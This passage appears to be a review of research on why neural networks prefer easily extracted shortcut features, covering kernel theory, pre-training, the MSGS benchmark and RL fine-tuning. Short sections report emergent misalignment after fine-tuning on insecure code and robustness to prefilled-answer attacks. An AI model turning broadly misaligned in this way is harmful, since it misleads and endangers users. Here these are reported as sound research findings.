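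## Why networks favour features that are easy to extract

Lovering and colleagues found correlations in language models, but these do not explain why a network favours the feature it learns more easily when another would fit the data just as well. Experiments on much smaller networks help explain this, because researchers can choose both features and, in the simplest cases, calculate the outcome exactly.

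### A linear example

Suppose every input is a pair of numbers, (3*z*, *z*), and the label is *z*. Either number is enough to work out the label, but the first is three times as large. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results:

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Any weights with 3*w*₁ + *w*₂ = 1 fit these data perfectly. The weights (1/3, 0) use only the first feature, and (0, 1) only the second.

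Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the error. A small change in *w*₁ alters the output three times as much as the same change in *w*₂, so each step moves *w*₁ three times as far. If both weights start at zero, they stay in the ratio 3 to 1 until the model fits the data, at *w*₁ = 0.3 and *w*₂ = 0.1. The output is then

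$$0.3 \times 3z + 0.1 \times z = 0.9z + 0.1z$$

The larger feature is three times the size of the smaller one but supplies nine times as much of the output, because it produces a larger weight and that weight then multiplies a larger number. If the features conflict, as in the input (3, −1), the output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the model follows the larger one.

These weights also have the smallest sum of squares of any that fit (0.10, compared with 0.11 for the first feature alone and 1 for the second alone). Gradient descent finds them even though the training objective doesn't penalise large weights, because it starts from zero and moves only in the direction of the training inputs.

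The outcome changes once the data separate the features. Suppose the smaller feature is the target, both features take only the values +1 and −1 before scaling, and they disagree in 1% of the training examples. Now only the weights (0, 1) fit every example, and a linear model that trains for long enough will reach them however large the other feature is. But it first moves close to (0.3, 0.1), which fits the 99% of examples where the features agree, and only then shifts its reliance to the smaller feature. The second stage is about 280 times slower than the first, and would be about 29 times slower with 10% counterexamples and about 2,800 times slower with 0.1%. If training stops too early, the model gets the counterexamples wrong even though the data determine the right rule. In this toy case, then, ease of learning and evidence, the two factors that Lovering and colleagues studied, together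 set how long the model relies on the wrong feature.

### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) studied the same trade-off in networks too complex to solve by hand. The paper distinguishes a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it from the input.

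Their artificial datasets have two labels and two features. Each feature is a random number that tends to be positive for one label and negative for the other, and its predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label. The "core" feature always has a predictivity of 0.9, and the "shortcut" feature's predictivity is the same or lower. The core feature is not a target feature in the strict sense, because it is wrong for a tenth of the examples.

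They varied availability in two ways. Amplification multiplies a feature by a constant before spreading it over an input of 100 numbers. Nesting passes the feature through one or more layers of a random network first, so the trained network has to undo those layers to recover it.

Even an ideal classifier would make some use of both features, so Hermann and colleagues measured how far each network departed from the ideal:

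$$\text{shortcut bias} = \text{reliance of the network} - \text{reliance of the optimal classifier}$$

Reliance on the shortcut was measured by testing the network on a grid of 900 combinations of the two features. The score is how closely the network's answers matched the sign of the shortcut, minus how closely they matched the sign of the core feature. It runs from −1, for a network that follows only the core feature, to 1, for one that follows only the shortcut.

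Each network trained on 3,200 examples. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks favoured the more available one. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they favoured it even if it was less predictive. In one setting that produced a bias, the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and had a predictivity of 0.85. Deeper networks were more biased in that setting. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut also created a bias. A factor of 64 is large, and we cannot learn from the artificial data how much features differ in real inputs.

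Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but adding just one hidden layer of nonlinear units produced a bias. (The usual nonlinear unit is the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.) The linear networks had plenty of evidence to correct for feature size because, with both predictivities at 0.9, the two features' signs disagree in about one example in eight. The data in the linear example did not separate the features in this way, so the model there clearly favoured the larger one.

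Hermann and colleagues then repeated the test with images that each contained a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut and the square's colour was the core feature. They trained ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, and found that its bias towards the circle grew as the circle became larger relative to the square. When the circle had four times the square's area, the network was biased towards it even if its colour was less predictive than the square's.

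In natural images the background often covers more of the picture than the object does, which may be one reason image classifiers rely on it. Hermann and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Networks relied less on the background when the bird was larger, or when the researchers removed the background's colour or parts of the background.

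### The kernel account

To explain the bias, Hermann and colleagues used a theory that treats a neural network as a linear model with a different set of inputs. Let θ₀ be the network's parameters at the start of training. If training changes them only a little, the output is approximately

$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient ∇*f* lists how much the output for input *x* would change if each parameter changed slightly. As long as these gradients stay roughly constant, the network behaves like a linear model that receives the gradients in place of the original inputs. Researchers call this lazy training. The neural tangent kernel, or NTK, is the product of two inputs' gradients:

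$$k(x,x') = \nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In the linear example, the gradient is the input, so for two examples with values *z* and *z*′ the kernel is 9*zz*′ + *zz*′. The larger feature contributes nine tenths of the kernel, so it ends up producing nine tenths of the output.

Now consider the errors on all the training examples together. An eigenfunction of the kernel is a pattern of errors that training shrinks without changing its shape, and its eigenvalue λ gives the speed. Any set of errors is a sum of such patterns. With a squared-error loss, each pattern shrinks independently:

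$$\text{error}_i(t) = \text{error}_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

where η is the learning rate and *t* is the training time. A pattern with an eigenvalue of 10 halves in a tenth of the time that a pattern with an eigenvalue of 1 needs. In the linear example with 1% counterexamples, the eigenvalues are about 9.96 and 0.036, which is why the second stage was about 280 times slower. In general, a network learns a feature quickly if the feature's labels line up with eigenfunctions that have large eigenvalues. Such a feature should also have a short description length.

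Hermann and colleagues applied this theory to very wide networks with one hidden layer, and calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a rescaling of each feature. They proved that a linear network is always equally sensitive to both. In a ReLU network, the difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as

$$a_1^2\mu_1^2 - a_2^2\mu_2^2$$

where *a* is a feature's amplification and μ, its average distance from zero before amplification, increases with its predictivity. If the features are equally predictive, the network is always more sensitive to the more available one. Predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85 correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature has the greater influence once its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the other's.

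The linear theorem shows less than it seems to, because its sensitivity measure ignores the overall size of a function. For amplifications of 3 and 1 and μ = 1, the only eigenfunction that matters in the linear network is 0.3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, which is also the solution of the linear example. Rescaling a feature changes only the overall size of this function, so the measure classes the network as unbiased even though the network draws 90% of its output from the larger feature. The ReLU theorem relies on several approximations, including a simplified kernel and very little variation among examples with the same label. The two sensitivities also differ only from the ninth derivative onwards, so the theorem gives the direction of the bias but gives little information about its size.

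A feature's frequency, as well as its size, can raise its eigenvalue. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks on data that fall into clusters, some common (waterbirds on water) and some rare (waterbirds on land). They proved that clusters with more examples produce larger eigenvalues, so a network learns the features of the larger clusters first.

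This preference can also last after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie at right angles to one another, the final weight on the direction of cluster *k* has the magnitude

$$\frac{\pi_k m_k}{V + \pi_k m_k^2}$$

where π is the cluster's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its centre from zero, and *V* is the average variance within clusters. Take two clusters with *m* = 1, one with 47.5% of the data and the other with 2.5%. If *V* is 0.5, the weights are 0.49 and 0.05. If *V* is only 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.96. When examples vary a lot within a cluster, more training time will not remove the imbalance, unlike in the linear example, where the target feature fit every label exactly.

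Another explanation attributes shortcuts to the max-margin bias. With the usual classification loss, training keeps pushing outputs further from the boundary between the labels, which can favour shortcuts. Lim and colleagues showed that a strong penalty on large outputs makes a linear network behave as if it had trained on squared error, which still favours the larger clusters. The max-margin bias therefore cannot be the whole cause.

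They also proposed a measure of availability that works on real networks. The measure is how closely a set of labels lines up with the kernel eigenfunctions that have the largest eigenvalues. For a pre-trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on photographs of celebrities, shortcut labels scored higher than the correct labels.

A researcher could calculate this score before fine-tuning and might use it to predict which features the model will use, but Lim and colleagues did not test it this way. They chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the trained network's predictions on test images. They also note that a larger *m* raises a feature's eigenvalue but can lower its final weight, so the features a network learns fastest may not be the ones that influence it most in the end.

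### What pre-training changes

The kernel depends on the parameters at the start of training, so the starting network should affect which feature the trained network uses. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found signs of this in networks that started from random parameters. They generated images of objects with different shapes, textures and colours, and trained linear probes on two untrained image networks. Colour was the easiest to read from the activations, followed by shape and then texture. They then trained the networks on images in which two of these properties predicted the label perfectly. The order stayed the same after training, with colour easier to read than shape, and shape easier to read than texture. In some layers of one network, training made the less favoured property harder to read.

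A second experiment also tested behaviour. The inputs were lists of 32 binary digits. Half of the digits carried a feature that a linear model can extract, and the other half carried one that requires a nonlinear calculation. The network relied more on the easier feature even when that feature matched the label only 80% of the time and the harder one matched it 90% of the time. The easier feature had also been easier to read before training.

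Unlike in the experiments of Lovering and colleagues, probe accuracy matched the networks' preferences here, probably because these untrained networks represented some features much better than others. However, the image result is based on only two pairs of features.

Fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained network, and pre-training can change a feature's availability by making the feature larger. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculated this effect for very wide linear networks with unlimited pre-training data. Pre-training multiplies the kernel by 1 + χ in the direction of the feature it taught and leaves the other directions unchanged. The more the network changed its features during pre-training, the larger χ is. Suppose two features have the same size in the fine-tuning inputs and predict the labels equally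 well. Without pre-training, each would supply half of the output. If pre-training has taught one of them with χ = 8, the kernel is nine times as large in that direction, which has the same effect as tripling the feature in the input, and that feature supplies 90% of the output.

Pre-training can also make a feature more linear, which amounts to removing nesting. Even before fine-tuning, for example, BERT computes much of who did what to whom, so a classifier on top does not have to compute it from the words.

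Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, derived a rule for the solution that fine-tuning selects. They studied diagonal linear networks, in which each input feature passes through its own pair of weights, and the product of the two is the feature's coefficient. Among all the coefficients that fit the new data, fine-tuning picks those with the smallest total penalty. For a feature with a large coefficient from pre-training, the penalty is approximately

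$$\frac{\beta_{\text{new}}^2}{|\beta_{\text{pre}}|}$$

The penalty for using a feature is therefore smaller when its pre-trained coefficient is large. If two equally large features fit the new labels and pre-training gave them coefficients of 9 and 1, the first again contributes 0.9 of the output and the second 0.1. For features that pre-training did not use, the penalty is instead proportional to the size of the new coefficient, which favours solutions with only a few new features. In simulations, fine-tuned networks reused old features and still learned new ones when the task required them.

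### When fine-tuning changes the features

The kernel account assumes that the gradients stay nearly constant during training. It cannot hold for both pre-training and fine-tuning, because in the infinitely wide networks for which the theory is exact, pre-training would leave the features as they were at random initialization. Yang and Hu (2020) proved this in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* and called it a fatal weakness of the theory as a model of real networks. The account can still describe fine-tuning alone if the kernel is computed from the pre-trained parameters.

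*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) tested that version on RoBERTa, using 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. On 12 tasks, a model based on the fixed kernel did about as well as fine-tuning, and on eight, fine-tuning consistently behaved as the kernel account requires. One of the tasks where the account failed was MNLI, the dataset on which BERT learned to rely on word overlap. With 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 68.7% accuracy on MNLI and the kernel model only 60.4%.

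The kernel model also did worse when Malladi and colleagues added a new classifier to RoBERTa than when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word. With a new classifier, its accuracy was up to 16 points below that of fine-tuning on some tasks, compared with about 3 points in the missing-word format. Lovering and colleagues used added classifiers, so the kernel model may describe their experiments poorly.

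Developers can make the linear approximation more accurate by keeping the model close to its pre-trained parameters. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small part of RoBERTa to judge whether sentences are grammatically acceptable, and added a penalty for moving away from the starting point. The difference between the model's outputs and those of its linear approximation was 1.47 without the penalty and 1.06 with the strongest penalty. Moderate penalties left accuracy at about 80%. On a second task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the difference was largest under a weak penalty, so adding a penalty does not always make the approximation more accurate. Researchers also use the approximation for larger models. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) includes a check of it on LLaMA-3-8B,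 which has about 64 times as many parameters as the version of RoBERTa in these tests.

Without such a penalty, fine-tuning can change the features considerably. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning made word overlap much easier to extract from BERT. Comparisons of models that differ only in their pre-training seed also suggest that fine-tuning changes representations.

If we replace each weight in the linear example with a product of two equal weights, as in a diagonal linear network, each product grows in proportion to its current size, so an early lead compounds. With the same inputs (3*z*, *z*) and both products starting at 0.0001, the larger feature eventually supplies 99.9% of the output, compared with 90% in the original example. But if pre-training has already raised the smaller feature's product to 0.1, the smaller feature supplies 83%. A network that changes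 its features can therefore favour the larger feature much more strongly than the fixed kernel predicts, and pre-training can reverse that preference by giving the smaller feature a head start.

Lippl and Lindsey also identified a regime between these extremes, which they call nested feature selection, where the network relies on only a small subset of the features from pre-training. They pre-trained a ResNet-18 on 98 categories of images and fine-tuned it on two others. When they shrank all its weights before fine-tuning, it became more accurate, and its activations showed the expected signs of this regime. A vision transformer, a different type of image network, showed the same signs without shrinking.

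Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, extended this analysis to a wider range of starting weights and found four regimes. In two of them, fine-tuning reaches the same solution whatever the network learned in pre-training. The regime depends partly on how large the weights were before pre-training and how their sizes differed between layers. They confirmed that these settings affect generalization in ResNets and in small transformers trained on arithmetic. Two pre-trained networks could therefore represent a feature equally well but use it to different degrees after fine-tuning, so a forecast based only on probing their activations would miss the difference.

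## How much pre-training a preference takes

In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much pre-training text a language model needs before it represents a grammatical feature, and how much before it prefers that feature to a superficial one. They pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch on text from Wikipedia and the e-book site Smashwords, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pre-trained on about 30 billion words.

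Where Lovering and colleagues compared pairs of features within one model, this experiment keeps the pairs the same and changes the pre-training.

### The Mixed Signals Generalization Set

The dataset, known as MSGS, pairs each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features:

| Type | Feature | Sentence with it | Sentence without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic | Irregular past-tense verb | The cats slept. | The cats meow. |
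| Linguistic | Adjective | Lincoln was tall. | Lincoln was president. |
| Linguistic | Control construction | Sue is eager to sleep. | Sue is likely to sleep. |
| Linguistic | Main verb in the "-ing" form | Cats who eat mice are purring. | Cats who are eating mice purr. |
| Surface | Starts with "the" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | Longer than a set length | The cat chased a mouse. | The cat meowed. |
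| Surface | Contains "the" | That cat chased the mouse. | That cat chased a mouse. |
| Surface | "The" comes before "a" | The cat chased a mouse. | A cat chased the mouse. |
| Surface | Title case | The Cat Chased a Mouse. | The cat chased a mouse. |

(In the control construction, Sue is both the one who is eager and the one who would sleep. "Likely" describes the event, not Sue.)

Each of the nine features has a control task, in which the labels depend on that feature alone. A model that learns the task can represent the feature. The 20 ambiguous tasks each combine a linguistic and a surface feature that give the same labels throughout training but opposite labels in the test. One of them pairs the form of the main verb with the word "the":

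| Use | Sentence | Main verb in "-ing" form? | Contains "the"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | These men weren't hating that this person who sang tunes destroyed the vase. | Yes | Yes |
| Training | These men hated that this person who sang tunes was destroying some vase. | No | No |
| Test | These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children. | Yes | No |
| Test | These reports that all students were building the school had impressed some children. | No | Yes |

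All four sentences contain an "-ing" verb, so a model has to find the main verb to apply the linguistic rule. The test sentences use different templates from the training sentences, so a model can't succeed by memorising the training templates. A model that learned the linguistic rule answers yes to the first test sentence and no to the second, while a model that learned to look for "the" does the reverse.

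The linguistic bias score summarises the answers. It is the Matthews correlation between a model's answers and the labels that the linguistic feature gives:

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{ab - cd}{\sqrt{(a+c)(a+d)(b+c)(b+d)}}$$

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and *c* and *d* are the numbers of wrong yes and no answers. A score of 1 means the model always followed the linguistic feature, and −1 means it always followed the surface feature. If the two labels are equally common and the model errs equally often on both, the score is twice the accuracy minus 1, so −0.5 corresponds to 25% correct.

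Unlike the English test of Lovering and colleagues, MSGS includes target-only sentences. A model that outputs yes only when both features are present would output no for every test sentence. That counts as a score of 0, so the model could not be mistaken for one that had learned the linguistic rule.

In some runs, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training set (10, 30 or 100 sentences in 10,000) with disambiguating examples. Of the four simple rules that fit ambiguous data, only the linguistic one also fits these examples, because they include both target-only and spurious-only sentences. The researchers fine-tuned every model on every task with three learning rates, for 3,471 runs in all.

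### Representing a feature and preferring it

Most models did almost perfectly on the control tasks, including many with little pre-training. The exceptions were the tasks testing for an adjective or the control construction, which models with less than 100 million words of pre-training learned poorly. Warstadt and colleagues excluded a result on an ambiguous task if the same model and learning rate had scored below 0.7, or roughly 85% accuracy, on the control task for either feature. The remaining failures therefore mostly come from models that represented the linguistic feature but did not prefer it.

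These are the overall results on the ambiguous tasks:

| Words of pre-training | Usual choice without disambiguating examples | Share of disambiguating examples at which the linguistic rule took over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Surface | Not fully, even at 1% |
| 10 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | Surface | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | Surface | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
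| About 30 billion | Mixed, more often linguistic | Already partly at 0% |

Even models pre-trained on a billion words usually chose the surface rule unless the fine-tuning data contained evidence against it. Only RoBERTa-base chose the linguistic rule with some regularity when every fine-tuning example fit both rules, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time. Among the models that preferred surface features on such data, those with more pre-training needed fewer counterexamples to switch to the linguistic rule.

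In *Mini Minds*, Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin (2023) found a similar gap in two small models they trained on 10 million words. The models scored above 0.9 on most of the control tasks but lower on the ambiguous ones.

The averages don't show how much the results differed between surface features. Most models preferred the linguistic feature to sentence length, even without disambiguating examples. *More Room for Language* (2024), which fine-tuned each of its models 20 times on each pair, found that length was the hardest surface feature to detect, so this preference fits the idea that models favour features they can extract easily. In Lovering and colleagues' English pairs, however, length was far easier to extract than the filler-gap rule. The two sets of templates differ, but the same surface feature could well be easier to extract than the linguistic feature in some pairs and harder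 in others.

The models favoured title case more than any other surface feature. When it competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed only 10 disambiguating examples to adopt the linguistic rule. The models pre-trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100 to do so reliably. The 1-million-word models never adopted it, although they eventually stopped following title case. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", only RoBERTa-base usually chose the linguistic rule without any disambiguating examples.

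The threshold, somewhere between 1 and 30 billion words, is rough. RoBERTa-base is the only model at the upper end, and its training text includes news and web pages that the other models were not trained on. The 1-million-word models were also smaller, with 45 million parameters against 125 million for the rest.

### Later scores on the same tasks

The BabyLM Challenge, a 2023 competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, used six of the MSGS pairs. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for the entries and for two models with far more pre-training, RoBERTa-base and Meta's Llama 2 70B. ELC-BERT and Contextualizer won the tracks with a 100-million-word limit.

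| Linguistic and surface feature | Llama 2 70B | RoBERTa-base | ELC-BERT | Contextualizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control construction; contains "the" | 0.93 | 0.46 | −0.51 | 0.88 |
| Control construction; "the" before "a" | 0.23 | −0.58 | −0.46 | 0.71 |
| Main verb; contains "the" | −0.77 | −0.95 | 0.71 | −0.32 |
| Main verb; "the" before "a" | −0.96 | −0.94 | 0.97 | 0.30 |
| Adjective; contains "the" | −0.19 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
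| Adjective; "the" before "a" | −0.74 | −0.57 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| Average | −0.24 | −0.37 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

Llama 2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) yet favoured surface features overall, while two models trained on a tiny fraction of that text leaned slightly the other way. The amount of text doesn't determine the preference on its own. One possible reason for the small models' preference is that they trained on the same text many times. ELC-BERT made more than 450 passes, so it processed about as many training samples as BERT. Its architecture also differs from RoBERTa's.

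RoBERTa-base's average of −0.37 is hard to reconcile with the 2020 result. The choice of pairs may explain part of the difference, since the six pairs leave out sentence length, against which linguistic features did best, though they also leave out title case, against which linguistic features did worst. The 2020 paper also gave the form of the main verb as an example of a feature that RoBERTa-base preferred to the presence of "the", but the later score on that pair was −0.95.

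Chance in fine-tuning probably matters too. Charpentier and Samuel (2023), in *Not all layers are equally as important*, fine-tuned their ELC-BERT several times and got an average score of −0.26 with a standard deviation of 0.5, compared with the 0.10 it scored in the competition. One score for a single pair is therefore weak evidence about what a model prefers. The 2020 trend across amounts of pre-training is based on thousands of runs, so it is more reliable than any one cell in the table above.

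### What a probe would have to measure

A model pre-trained on 100 million words and RoBERTa-base would get nearly the same result on a test of whether they represent these features. The two often learn different rules from the same fine-tuning data, and such a test cannot predict that difference.

A more graded measure of the linguistic features would probably not be enough either. In *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) probed the same 13 models for ten kinds of mostly grammatical and semantic information, such as parts of speech and who did what to whom. They estimate that models made 90% of their total improvement in probe performance with fewer than 20 million words. Most of the reduction in description length also occurred by 100 million words. But performance after fine-tuning on harder language-understanding tasks improved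 fastest beyond 1 billion words.

The remaining change in preference could come from a further rise in relative extractability. But if the linguistic feature's description length hardly falls after 100 million words, relative extractability can rise much further only if the surface feature becomes harder to extract. Zhang and colleagues did not probe surface features, so their results don't show whether this happens. They also kept the pre-trained model frozen, so their probes might miss changes in how quickly the whole network learns a feature.

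Measuring both description lengths for all 20 MSGS pairs in all 13 models could test this. If the ratio between them rose with pre-training and predicted how many counterexamples each model needed, that would be much better evidence for the 2021 hypothesis than correlations between different pairs. If the ratio stayed flat while the preferences changed, extractability would not fully explain them, and another factor would be involved, perhaps the size of the network's starting weights.

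### Preferences that change between checkpoints

The MSGS results suggest that a preference for deeper features grows slowly as pre-training continues. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) found much less steady change across checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They studied OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of openly released models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

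Most of their tests use prompts instead of fine-tuning, but several have the same logic as MSGS. One prompt shows solved arithmetic problems whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, in order, then asks for 68 − 60. The correct answer is 8, but continuing the pattern gives 4. After 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, OLMo3-32B answered 81% of such prompts correctly. At 2.19 trillion tokens it scored 0%, and at 2.21 trillion it was back to 81.7%.

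Another test gave OLMo3-32B about 90 biographical facts about Adolf Hitler without naming him. From 2 trillion tokens of pre-training onwards, the model identified him about 90% of the time. When a question required a further step, such as naming his doctor, accuracy varied between 20% and 95% from one checkpoint to the next. So the model could usually work out who he was, but did not reliably use that to answer further questions.

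Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned the checkpoints. In one experiment, they used computer code with security flaws, which can lead to emergent misalignment, or broad harmful behaviour after narrow harmful training. The fine-tuning made some checkpoints more likely to choose misaligned answers to unrelated questions, such as a request for marital advice, and others slightly less likely. The direction of the change switched repeatedly over the course of pre-training. Results also rose and fell in a second experiment, which taught models the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and then asked what the function was.

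Measurement noise does not easily explain the swings in the prompt tests. Scores on ten ordinary datasets stayed stable across the same checkpoints, and the swings remained when the researchers measured probabilities instead of right and wrong answers. One further training step hardly changed the answers, so they did not depend on the exact step at which a checkpoint was saved. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. Wen and colleagues did not run these checks on the fine-tuning results, although they averaged those results over four random seeds. The slight decreases in misalignment could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the differences between checkpoints that became clearly more misaligned and those that barely changed.

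Wen and colleagues suggest that general solutions compete with shallow ones for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determine which prevail. In support, they continued training one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on text from periods when its performance on the sums had risen, and separately on text from periods when it had fallen. Performance rose steadily with the first kind of text and fell steadily with the second, while random text produced more swings. The experiment covers only one test and does not show what changed inside the network.

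### Whether this contradicts gradual acquisition

The two findings are compatible if the gradual trend holds only on average. Each pre-training set used by Warstadt and colleagues is ten times the size of the one before, except the last, which is about thirty times the size. OLMo3, by contrast, saw only about 1% more text between 2.17 and 2.19 trillion tokens. A preference can become more common over a thousandfold increase in data and still appear and disappear over much smaller increases. Wen and colleagues also conclude that models generalize more often with more parameters and more pre-training.

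Other work on checkpoints supports an overall trend. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) continued the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo 2 models on text that included facts about eight invented entities, grouped into categories by shared properties. They then tested whether a property learned for one entity transferred more strongly to the other member of its category than to outsiders. With a few exceptions, this difference was larger in models that started from later checkpoints. The measure averages over 1,000 training steps and three sets of invented words, which may smooth out short swings. When the amount of data was fixed, larger models showed a smaller effect, possibly because they memorised the individual facts faster. In *CxMP* (2026), a test of how well models understand grammatical constructions, checkpoints' answers were random at first, then relied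 on shallow cues, and later became more accurate.

The swings weaken conclusions from single models. RoBERTa-base is the endpoint of one training run, so its preference on a particular pair might have been different if its developers had stopped training slightly earlier. The general trend in the number of counterexamples needed is better supported, because it also appears among the 12 smaller models.

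Changing the content of pre-training can affect the outcome of harmful fine-tuning less than the choice of checkpoint did here. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pre-training data differed in how they portrayed AI. All four became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets, and no pre-training mix was consistently better. But in a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) found that misbehaviour on a hard task spread further when pre-training had included more examples of it. The spread, as a ratio to the change on the fine-tuned task, rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

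To make forecasts, researchers should therefore measure the exact checkpoint they plan to fine-tune. If the 2021 hypothesis is right, relative extractability should also swing between neighbouring checkpoints, and checking this would be a demanding test of the hypothesis. Wen and colleagues instead measured how complex a model's activations and gradients are. When they used the best layer for each measure, the average correlations with performance on their prompt tests were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers selected in the same way reached 0.4. The same measure could correlate positively at one layer and negatively at another. None of these measures compares two candidate features, so their failure is little evidence about relative extractability.

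The prompt tests themselves were more useful. Wen and colleagues picked two OLMo3-32B checkpoints, one that did consistently well on the tests (after 4.5 trillion tokens of pre-training) and one that did poorly (after 4.9 trillion), and gave both the same further training. After training on mathematics, the first scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. After general training with a small amount of safety data, the first scored 53% and the second 21% on robustness to attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer. The first also did better than the final pre-training checkpoint. Because the two were chosen for their contrasting scores, the tests would probably separate ordinary checkpoints less clearly.

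## Reinforcement learning and easily extracted features

Most of the fine-tuning experiments so far gave the model a correct answer for every training example. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own response, receives a score called the reward, and becomes more likely to write responses that score well. As with correct answers, several features may fit the rewards equally well.

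Evidence in the training data may influence a model less in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. A low reward indicates only that a response was poor, so the model has to happen on a better one before training can reinforce it, whereas a label supplies the right answer even if the model would never have produced it. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, Cruz, Pona and colleagues therefore tested whether relative extractability and the spurious-only rate still predict which feature a model uses.

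### Positive and negative film reviews

Cruz and colleagues trained the smallest version of GPT-2 to continue film reviews. Each prompt was 16 tokens long, and the model added 48 more. The continuation was supposed to be positive if the prompt had the target feature and negative if it did not. GPT-2 tends to write positive text, so the researchers started from a copy already fine-tuned on film reviews, which did not have this tendency. Both kinds of continuation then occurred often enough to earn reward.

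A second language model, fine-tuned to judge sentiment, scored how positive the text was. With *x* for the prompt, *y* for the continuation, *M* for the sentiment score and *t*(*x*) = 1 when the target feature is present, the reward was

$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=1 \\ -M(x+y) & \text{if } t(x)=0 \end{cases}$$

which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The spurious feature is absent from the formula and matters only because it accompanies the target in the training prompts. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that makes better-than-expected responses more likely while limiting the size of each update.

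Unlike the English test of 2021, this one included target-only prompts, though only in testing. They help to separate the rules a model might have learned:

| When the model writes positive text | Both | Neither | Spurious only | Target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target feature present | High reward | High | High | High |
| Spurious feature present | High | High | Low | Low |
| Both present | High | High | High | Low |
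| At least one present | High | High | Low | High |
| Never | Low | High | High | Low |

Cruz and colleagues put most of the features in a short prefix before the review. They measured description lengths as Lovering and colleagues had, averaging over five runs of each probe:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL of target (bits) | MDL of spurious feature (bits) | Relative extractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
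| Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | Starts with a hyphen | 907 | 171 | 0.19 |
| High rating, such as 8/10 | The word "review" after the rating | 207 | 117 | 0.57 |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | Starts with "A" | 174 | 113 | 0.65 |
| Dollar sign, placed after any hash sign | Hash sign | 127 | 169 | 1.33 |
| Dollar sign, placed before any hash sign | Hash sign | 107 | 169 | 1.58 |
| Starts with a hyphen | Even number of spaces in the first 11 tokens | 159 | 897 | 5.64 |

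When the training prompts contained no counterexamples, the average reward on spurious-only and target-only prompts rose with relative extractability, as the 2021 hypothesis predicts. For the three pairs with ratios above 1, reward on spurious-only prompts was high whatever the rate of counterexamples. The other three pairs required counterexamples, and more of them when the target was harder. The "film" pair required a spurious-only rate of 0.01, the rating pair 0.05 and the space-counting pair 0.5. In a training set of 24,576 prompts, those rates are about 250, 1,200 and 12,300 counterexamples.

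The order of the first two could be luck, because their ratios (0.65 and 0.57) each have a standard deviation of 0.05. The space-counting result has a different problem.

### The collapse on the hardest pair

At high spurious-only rates, the space-counting model's reward on "both" prompts dropped sharply. Cruz and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write negative text regardless of the prompt. The arithmetic makes this plausible. At a rate *p*, the training set is split as follows:

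$$\text{spurious-only} = p, \qquad \text{both} = \text{neither} = \frac{1-p}{2}$$

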